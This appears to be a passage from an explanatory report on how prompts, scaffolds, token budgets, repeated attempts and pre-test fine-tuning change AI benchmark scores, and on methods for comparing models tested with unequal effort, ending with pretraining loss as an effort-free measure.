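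Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts from these data. The "low elicitation" forecast used 17 models in their own scaffold, and the "high elicitation" forecast added the leaderboard results. For both, they extrapolated the frontier's ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and converted the ratings into benchmark scores. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. In log-odds, the gap between low and high elicitation widens from 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1.7 in these forecasts. According to Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation where several of the researchers worked, the frontier would reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low.

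The gap then narrowed. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, probably close to the highest possible given the benchmark's defective items. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, but that difference is unlikely to explain a score so far above 54%. Low-effort scores had risen much faster than they expected, perhaps because developers now train models on this kind of work. They had warned that their method left out models trained to reason at length.

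### Prompts

If training now does what careful prompts used to do, prompts should matter less for newer models. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested this on three pairs of models with 195 Python programming tasks. Two worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 Turbo solve about 8 more tasks but GPT-4o only 2 more. The pattern reversed for the Qwen models. With the examples, the older one solved about 4 fewer tasks and the newer one about 2 more. When told to think step by step, Mistral-7B solved about 7 more tasks and Mistral Large about 3 fewer.

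Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of prompt techniques changes differently across generations in each model family. But the differences amount to only a few tasks, and one of the two Mistral models is about 17 times the size of the other, so that pair is weak evidence about generations. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found a clearer reversal on school mathematics. An elaborate prompt, full of rules to prevent common-sense mistakes, helped GPT-4o but worsened the results of a more advanced model because the model took the rules too literally.

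The apparent decline in the benefit of prompting may partly come from how researchers measure it. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is the difference between a model's accuracy with it and its accuracy when asked for the answer alone. But many models reason in writing even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared two baselines. In the *requested* baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the *forced* baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

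The strongest of the 36 models, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from step-by-step reasoning on competition mathematics against the requested baseline and 16.0 points against the forced one. When asked for the answer alone, it had given long answers to 79% of the questions. Among the 29 smaller open models that took the same test, the relationship between capability and the gain from reasoning also depended on the baseline. For each extra point of baseline accuracy, the gain rose by 0.03 points with the requested baseline and by 1.07 points with the forced one. On school mathematics, stronger models gained less than weaker ones against the requested baseline but more against the forced one.

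Adding example questions had a similarly ambiguous effect. Showing models five questions with only their final answers lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced baseline. The examples nearly stopped models from reasoning without being asked, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

Written reasoning can help a strong model as much as a weak one, or more, but the instruction to reason stops helping once a model reasons without it. An equal-effort comparison with a plain prompt counts that reasoning as part of the newer model's capability, which is reasonable because it comes from the model's training. But an older model tested with the same prompt loses the help that testers at the time would have given it.

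### Scaffolds and tools

Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles. The third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that the most capable models' scores would vary least between scaffolds. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

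| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The three Claude models follow the prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the strongest model, Opus 4.7, has the largest gap, from 56% in ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A statistical test across all the data confirmed that the scaffold effect differs between models, but in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. Limited room to improve may explain part of the pattern, since Opus already scored above 80% on the easier questions in the simplest scaffold.

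The ReAct scaffold had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, although people usually leave it on. All five models belonged to the same 2026 lineup, so the experiment compares strong models with weak ones and gives only indirect evidence about how new models differ from old ones.

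Coding benchmarks cover a longer period, but the comparisons are less controlled. On SWE-bench Verified, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in various scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In log-odds the spread falls from 0.8 to 0.2, although the second range mixes two models. The spread may have shrunk because the benchmark was close to its practical ceiling by then, rather than because newer models depend less on the scaffold. The scaffold still mattered on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The same paper cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified itself.

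A scaffold's measured effect also depends on which scaffold it is compared with. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's default scaffold, so the 9.5-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro may reflect a weak standard scaffold as much as a strong Claude Code. Some scaffolds differ mainly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports pass rates within 8 points of each other for the same model, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Under a tight token budget, a difference that large would also change scores.

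Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated a scaffold's general effect from its effect on particular models. They analysed about 30,000 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine agent benchmarks, using a relative of the item response model:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \beta_0 + u_m + u_a + u_{ma} + \text{task terms}$$

The term $u_m$ belongs to the model, $u_a$ to the scaffold, and $u_{ma}$ to the combination of the two. When all models use the same scaffold, $u_a$ raises or lowers their scores equally, so it can shift a trend up or down but can't change its slope or the models' ranking. The combination term $u_{ma}$ can change the ranking. It also changes the trend's slope if it tends to be larger for newer models, and otherwise it adds scatter.

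Hardy and colleagues measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. If we ignore noise from individual tasks, 0.15 means that the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds is more than five times the variance from the models' general ability, while 0.85 means that it is about a sixth as large. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.004 to 0.58. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because every new task repeats the same few scaffolds.

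The combination term is therefore large on at least some benchmarks, but Hardy and colleagues did not relate it to release dates, so their results can't separate tilt from scatter. A small test that did include an older model had too little data to separate them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching between four scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score by 4 tasks out of 15, and the scores of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 by 3 each. Repeating one of the Sonnet runs with nothing changed shifted its score by 2 tasks.

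### Budgets and repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues held the scaffold fixed and varied how much the models could do inside it. Their main experiment tested three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with ten runs per model and task. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and allowed up to 999 submissions. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary, which is called *context compaction*. Compaction was available in every run, so the study doesn't isolate its effect.

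The table gives three average gains, in points. The first comes from raising the budget above the usual level, the second from allowing more than one submission, and the third from splitting the largest budget among ten separate attempts and counting a success if any attempt worked.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget | Larger budget | More submissions | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
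| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The columns overlap and can't be added, because a model that submits more answers also uses more tokens. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rise strongly with a larger budget. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, don't rise even with a budget 600 times the usual one. Scores on the two programming benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, seem unaffected by a larger budget mainly because the usual budgets are already large. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success on these two rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens.

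Some of the gain from resubmission depends on feedback that a user could rarely give. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. This feedback is realistic for code, where a program can check the result, but much less so for an expert question whose answer nobody knows yet.

Whether newer or older models benefit more from extra testing effort depends on the kind of effort. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. But they gained less from ten separate attempts on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues also found that resubmission helped newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, since they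 solved more tasks at the first try and had less left to gain. A higher starting score can by itself shrink a gain measured in percentage points. With six models, even the strongest of these correlations with release date, −0.73 for ten attempts on TerminalBench, would arise by chance about one time in eighteen.

Evidence from outside this study also suggests that larger budgets favour newer models. In METR's 2024 experiments, agents built on GPT-4 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while all six of the newer models were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. Different tasks alone are unlikely to explain this 20-fold difference in budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that higher budgets reveal "faster frontier progress" as well as higher scores. Its data include 20 models from March 2023 to December 2025 on METR's tasks, and 11 more recent models on its own cybersecurity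 tasks.

AISI's explanation is that long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. Suppose a task uses a million tokens for every hour it would take a person. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then ends every attempt at a task longer than two and a half hours. This barely affects the score of a model with a 15-minute horizon, but a model that could otherwise manage ten-hour tasks appears limited to two-and-a-half-hour ones. The measured trend therefore bends downwards where progress has been greatest.

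Real tasks don't follow such a simple rule. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Yet when AISI measured cybersecurity time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in that set, which take people up to 12 hours. Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for the same task, as McFadyen and colleagues found on four of six benchmarks, so a fixed cap tends to limit them less. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much a cap distorts a trend for each set of tasks.

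### Fine-tuning, and the shortage of old models

The best evidence on fine-tuning is still the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that extra training before the test helps older models more. Together with the results for simple prompts, this suggests that a tester can still give an old model some of what developers now build into new ones. Large budgets are the clearest case of testing effort that helps newer models more, at least on long tasks, so a trend measured at a small fixed budget will probably understate recent progress compared with one measured at a large budget. Scaffolds often have large effects, but the studies show no general tendency for them to help older or newer models more. Their effects depend on the benchmark and the model family at least as much as on the model's strength.

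These results don't establish how much to adjust the slope of a trend line that starts in 2020. No experiment described here includes models older than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. McFadyen and colleagues' six models cover ten months, from May 2025 to March 2026. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers eighteen months with seven models, and all its performance gains from extra tokens come from two simulated attacks. The 20 models that AISI took from METR's data cover almost three years, but only the budget varied. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with the same low effort, but their high-effort scores came from whichever models other teams had chosen to work on.

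Extending the comparison to earlier years would require suitable tasks as well as access to the old models. GPT-3 would probably score zero on SWE-bench even with a better scaffold, because a modern agent can use up GPT-3's limit of about 2,000 tokens in a few steps. Worked examples did raise GPT-3's scores on the question-answering tests of 2020, but current models already score near the top of those tests, so more effort could raise their scores only slightly. To measure how the effect of testing effort changed over the whole period, testers would need to run models from each year with both low and high effort, on tasks where each model scores in the middle range both times.

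## Ways of correcting for unequal effort

Few testers can rerun every old model at every level of effort, so researchers have looked for easier ways to make scores comparable. The corrections differ in what they hold equal, such as the set-up, the testers' procedure or the model's preparation for the test. This determines whether the result is a customary-effort, equal-effort or best-effort comparison.

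### The same set-up for every model

The simplest correction is to test every model with the same prompt, scaffold and budget. Epoch AI does this for the benchmarks it runs itself. On most of its question-answering tests, every model is told to reason step by step and is given no worked examples. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average. Differences in score then come from the models, including how well each one performs with that set-up.

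Some models lose credit because they don't follow the required answer format. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives credit only for answers written as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% and an older Mistral model 13%, although blind guessing would give 25%. A score of 15% could come from a model that guessed every time and broke the format on two fifths of the questions, or from one that chose the right answer 40% of the time but broke the format on five eighths of them. Newer models probably lose less credit this way because their training covers such formats.

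Testing every model with the same set-up can also understate a strong model's ability. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes such gaps to different settings, but it often can't find the exact cause because other testers don't publish their prompts.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of set-up. In the worked example at the start, the gain was 25 points with the old elicitation and 35 with the new, even though both comparisons used equal effort. Testers with the resources should run one typical set-up from each period and report both gains.

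On simple tests, giving every model the same modern prompt is more likely to underrate old models than new ones because, as Epoch AI notes, prompts used to matter more than they now do for reasoning models. On agent tasks, using the same scaffold for every model could favour either old or new ones.

### The same procedure, with a set-up chosen for each model

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR at first ran most models in one scaffold, which it modified slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. It now follows the same procedure for each new model but lets the set-up vary. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

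Choosing the scaffold on development tasks and scoring it on separate tasks prevents an upward bias. If METR instead chose the scaffold with the highest score on the final tasks, that score would partly reflect luck. Luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to new ones.

The token check aims to ensure that no model fails for lack of tokens, rather than to give every model the same budget. This is fairer to models that work in different ways. But deciding whether a budget is sufficient takes judgement, since all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at 10 million tokens on one benchmark.

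This procedure can't give an old model techniques that nobody had invented when METR tested it. Unless METR retests it, a 2024 model keeps the score it got with 2024 scaffolds, and the result is a careful customary-effort comparison, which in the worked example would show the full 55-point gain. Retesting is slow, because even one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, METR's page still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

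The amount of tuning is also hard to standardise. Engineers may notice a fixable problem sooner in a model family they know well, and a written procedure doesn't remove that advantage.

### The best score on record

An analyst can also collect every published score for a model and keep the highest, instead of choosing one set-up. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It merges results only for models with the same name and release date, so successive versions of GPT-4o stay separate.

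The weakness is that the highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if no setting is better than another. Suppose a model's true score is 75% in every setting, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The table gives the average highest score.

| Settings tried | Average highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 78.1% |
| 8 | 79.3% |
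| 16 | 80.3% |

With four settings, the model gains about 0.17 in log-odds. If the same happened on every benchmark and their slopes were 1, the gain would look like almost four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier. Averaging over more benchmarks wouldn't help, because the error is nearly always upwards. Repeating each test helps, because averaging 16 runs cuts the chance variation in the score to a quarter of that of a single run.

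Some settings are also truly better than others, so a model tested in only one may never have been tested in its best. Many newer models come with several reasoning levels, while GPT-4 had none, so both effects usually favour newer models. An old model can also benefit if many teams built scaffolds around it, as they did around Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's published rule doesn't cover scaffolds built for a single benchmark, although including or excluding them could change a maximum score by almost 30 points.

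Developers can add to the problem by leaving out unflattering results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and reduces it by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering scores too.

An analyst can remove much of the bias by giving every model the same number of tries, for example by drawing two settings at random for each. If item-level results are available, the analyst can also choose each model's best setting on half of the items and take its score from the other half.

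### A boundary of attainable scores

A high percentile of scores across many models depends less on how many models are tested than the maximum does. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 models averages 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. The 98th percentile stays near 2.1 for any number of models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, applied this idea to post-training. Many developers can start from the same raw model and train it further in different ways, with very different results. The researchers asked how high such models can score, given the amount of computing that went into the raw model. For each benchmark they fitted

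$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), $y_0$ is the lowest attainable score and $y_0 + L$ the highest. Their fitting rule penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. The curve therefore settles where about 2% of the models are above it.

The study used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks to estimate a boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of computing should fall below. With $10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimated boundary is 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. To test whether the boundary moves over time, the study fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, across four periods ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the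 old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, the boundary kept rising. Better post-training had evidently raised the score attainable with a given amount of computing in mathematics, but had done little on the four benchmarks with stable boundaries.

The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve, so predicting the next few months was not very hard. All the leaderboard models were also tested in the same way, so the boundary accounts for differences in post-training but not in scaffolds or budgets.

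The boundary also depends on which models people choose to publish. If the number of models doubled and all the new ones were mediocre, the 98th percentile would drop to where the 96th used to be, even though the attainable scores hadn't changed. And if few developers have tried the best training method, their models may all be in the top 2% that the curve leaves out.

### The same training before the test

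Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the models' preparation equal instead, by giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. They measured newer models' lead over older ones by fitting

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

before and after the fine-tuning. Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in the original training, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point below which models can only guess. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing. After the fine-tuning, it was only half a point on both benchmarks.

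To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created an advantage whose cause they knew and tried to remove it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than the real ones between old and new models. When they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, each gap shrank to 0.6 points.

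The correction greatly reduces the apparent progress since November 2023. The researchers plotted the best score at each amount of training compute, once with the newer models and once without them, and measured the area between the two curves. Equal fine-tuning shrank that area to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. The area measures only progress at equal compute, so the correction doesn't affect the gains developers made by training newer models with more compute.

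Fine-tuning also helps comparisons across years by making a test informative for weaker models. Before fine-tuning, only models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP, such as one with 6.9 billion parameters, scored above chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, a model with 410 million parameters also scored above chance. An old model that would otherwise score at chance can then help link two periods.

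Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%. Much of the earlier disagreement seems to have come from unequal preparation.

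The result depends on the training material, however. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection was used. Many benchmarks also have no training set, so the evaluator has to pick one from elsewhere.

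Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first learns the test's format from that question through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. It then answers the benchmark's other questions many times each, without the answer key, and the training rewards the most common answer to each. Changing the starting question changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point.

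One test of this method compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base mathematics model, with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the published scores, those versions led by 27 points on average. When all the models were given the same preparation, the average lead almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage, so the correction doesn't simply make all models score the same.

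Rewarding the most common answer works only if the model is already right fairly often. The method also trains models on the test questions, which could inflate their scores. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions, the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the other.

Fine-tuning can bring out what a model already knows, which is elicitation, but it can also teach the model something new. The size of the change to the model gives some indication of which happened. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a raw model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that adjusting between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands closes 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text, which leaves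 little room for new knowledge. Much of the improvement on the tasks studied therefore probably came from abilities the raw model already had.

Equal fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most frontier models. The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, and the tests were questions with short answers. Nobody has shown that the same correction works for agents on tasks lasting hours. The correction also removes something users value, since a company that buys a newer model benefits from its preparation without doing any training.

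### Effort as a term in the formula

Another correction adds a term $E_s$ for set-up $s$ to the benchmark formula from item response theory:

$$\text{score}(m,b,s) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m + E_s - D_b)\big)$$

The set-up now has its own term, $E_s$, on the capability scale. One set-up is the reference, with $E_s = 0$, and $C_m$ is the model's capability in that set-up.

An analyst can't separate $E$ from $C$ with ordinary data. If testers ran all the old models in an old set-up and all the new models in a new one, the analyst could raise the new set-up's $E$ by 1 and lower every new model's $C$ by 1 without changing any predicted score. More scores of the same kind wouldn't help, so testers have to run at least one model in both set-ups.

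This example uses Epoch AI's slopes and difficulties for ARC-AGI and WeirdML to show what each rerun adds. Suppose an old model in the old set-up scores 25% on ARC-AGI (equivalent to an ECI of 140), and a new model in the new set-up scores 72% (equivalent to an ECI of 150).

1. Testers rerun the old model in the new set-up and it scores 38%, as a model at 143 would. The new set-up is therefore worth 3 points on the index. If it is worth the same to both models, the new model accounts for 7 of the 10 points.
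2. They rerun the new model in the old set-up. If the assumption of equal gains holds, it should score about 58%. If it scores 48% instead, as a model at 145 would, the new set-up is worth 5 points to the new model and only 3 to the old one.
3. They repeat the first rerun on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. A gain of 3 index points should raise the old model from 39% to only about 45%. A very different result would mean that the value of the set-up depends on the benchmark.

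After the second rerun, the new model's gain is 5 points in the old set-up and 7 in the new one. A single $E_s$ can't represent this, so the formula needs a separate effort term for each generation. The third rerun tests for a problem that is probably common. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, for example, a larger budget helped far more on FrontierMath than on HealthBench.

The result of a single rerun is also subject to chance. With 400 items, the first rerun's estimate of 3 points would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A useful design would therefore include several models from each generation and several benchmarks on which they score in the middle range. If the old models are no longer available, testers can still run new models in the old set-up. This measures how much the change of set-up affects new models' scores, but testers would have to assume that the effect on old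 models is the same.

For repeated attempts, the effect of effort can be calculated instead of estimated from reruns. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With ten attempts, the gains are

| One attempt | Ten attempts | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 65% | 2.8 |
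| 50% | 99.9% | 6.9 |

On questions that the model rarely solves, the gain in log-odds is close to $\ln k$, or 2.3 for $k = 10$ attempts, so a constant $E$ works well. The gain is much larger on easier questions, where a constant would be wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, handle this by applying the calculation to each question separately:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(1-\big(1-\sigma(d_j(\theta_i - z_j))\big)^k\Big)$$

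Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the difficulty and slope of question $j$. Working question by question is essential. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest still scores 50% after ten attempts, but a calculation from its average score would predict 99.9%.

The researchers tested the method on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question. They estimated the questions' difficulty from eight models, then predicted how the other four would improve with more attempts, using only 50 attempts per question. For almost every model and benchmark, these predictions were more accurate than the usual ones based on raw success rates from the same attempts. Ability measured on one year's AIME, a mathematics competition, also predicted results on the next year's.

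This method is promising for correcting scores that differ only in the number of attempts, but the test was small. Truong and colleagues dropped questions with extremely low success rates, where thousands of attempts could matter most. They also warn that difficulties estimated in one set-up may not hold in another. Their formula has no term for the uneven effect of a new tool, which can make one question trivial and leave the next as hard as before.

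### Converting effort into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed the value of elicitation in a different unit, the computing used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with computing $C$ reaches some score only with the help of a technique, and that without the technique it would take a model trained with $C'$ to match it. The *compute-equivalent gain* of the technique is then $C'/C$. (In this section's other formulas for capability, $C$ with a subscript stands for capability, not computing.)

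One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, compared with $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3. Toolformer nevertheless beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so

$$\frac{C'}{C} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 20$$

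The result is a lower limit because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 rather than just matching it. It is also approximate because the two models came from different developers, so some of the difference may come from their original training rather than the tools.

The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the task. Toolformer's ranged from 1 to more than 20. On general question answering, it beat a model trained with only 7 times as much compute, and on translation it did not improve significantly, even though it had a translation tool. Most techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

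The gain from a technique also depends on the model's size. Worked examples in the prompt did little for small models but a lot for large ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than an almost ninefold increase in size did, but the researchers found smaller gains from the technique in more recent models. Where a plain model can't do the task at any size, as with playing Minecraft, no increase in size would match the gain, so it can't be given a meaningful value.

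A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into units of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated that multiplying training compute by $F$ raises capability by $k \ln F$, with an average $k$ of 0.168 across three families of Llama models. On their scale, a technique with a gain of 20 adds $0.168 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.5 units, which is 11 months of progress at the frontier. This correction is right only if the technique helps equally on every benchmark, and Toolformer's tools helped more on some benchmarks than on others.

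The reverse conversion is much less certain. With the average $k$, a gain of 0.4 units from better elicitation equals an 11-fold increase in training compute, but $k$ ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so the equivalent increase could be anywhere from 7-fold to 28-fold. Training compute is a useful unit for showing policymakers how much a cheap technique can achieve, but a poor one for correcting a trend, because the conversion adds an error that the original scores didn't have.

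### Which comparison each method estimates

| Method | What it holds equal | Comparison it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up | Prompt, scaffold and budget | Equal effort, in that set-up | The set-up may suit some models better |
| Same procedure | How testers choose a set-up | Customary effort if testers run each model only at release; best effort if they retest old models with current techniques | Old models are expensive or impossible to retest |
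| Best score on record | Nothing | Best effort, approximately | Favours models with more recorded tries |
| 98th-percentile boundary | Training computing | Best effort in post-training, for a group of models | Depends on which models people publish |
| Same training before the test | Preparation for the task | Equal effort, after thorough preparation | Needs the weights and suitable training material |
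| Effort term | The set-up, by calculation | Equal effort, in any set-up that the reruns cover | Needs reruns from each generation |
| Compute-equivalent gain | The score, with and without a technique | None; it gives the size of an effort gain | Varies widely with the task and the model's size |

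## Pretraining loss: a measure taken before any elicitation

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a raw model predicts text. A developer can compute it before the model has learned to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools, so it includes no elicitation. Corrections for unequal testing effort, by contrast, all start from test scores, which already include some. Companies have rarely published their pretraining losses, partly because competitors could use them to judge how good a company's basic training is, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released several years of figures.

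### How loss and perplexity work

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

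$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is the loss, also called *cross-entropy loss* or *log-perplexity*. $N$ is the number of tokens predicted, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose that after "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, then "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives "chocolate" 1/2 and the other words the same probabilities has a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5.

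A good predictor is also a good compressor, because an efficient code uses few bits for tokens the predictor rates as likely. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test text, and a later model has about 0.76. A million tokens of that text would take up about 179 kilobytes when compressed with GPT-3.5 and about 137 with the later model.

### Why loss needs no elicitation

To measure loss, the tester gives every model the same text and records the probabilities each model assigns to it. The tester doesn't have to word an instruction, build a scaffold, choose a number of attempts or mark an answer. The same text gives informative results for both weak and strong models, so the tester doesn't need a bridge model either. Even written reasoning, the biggest recent change in how people use these models, does not lower perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes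 Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement.

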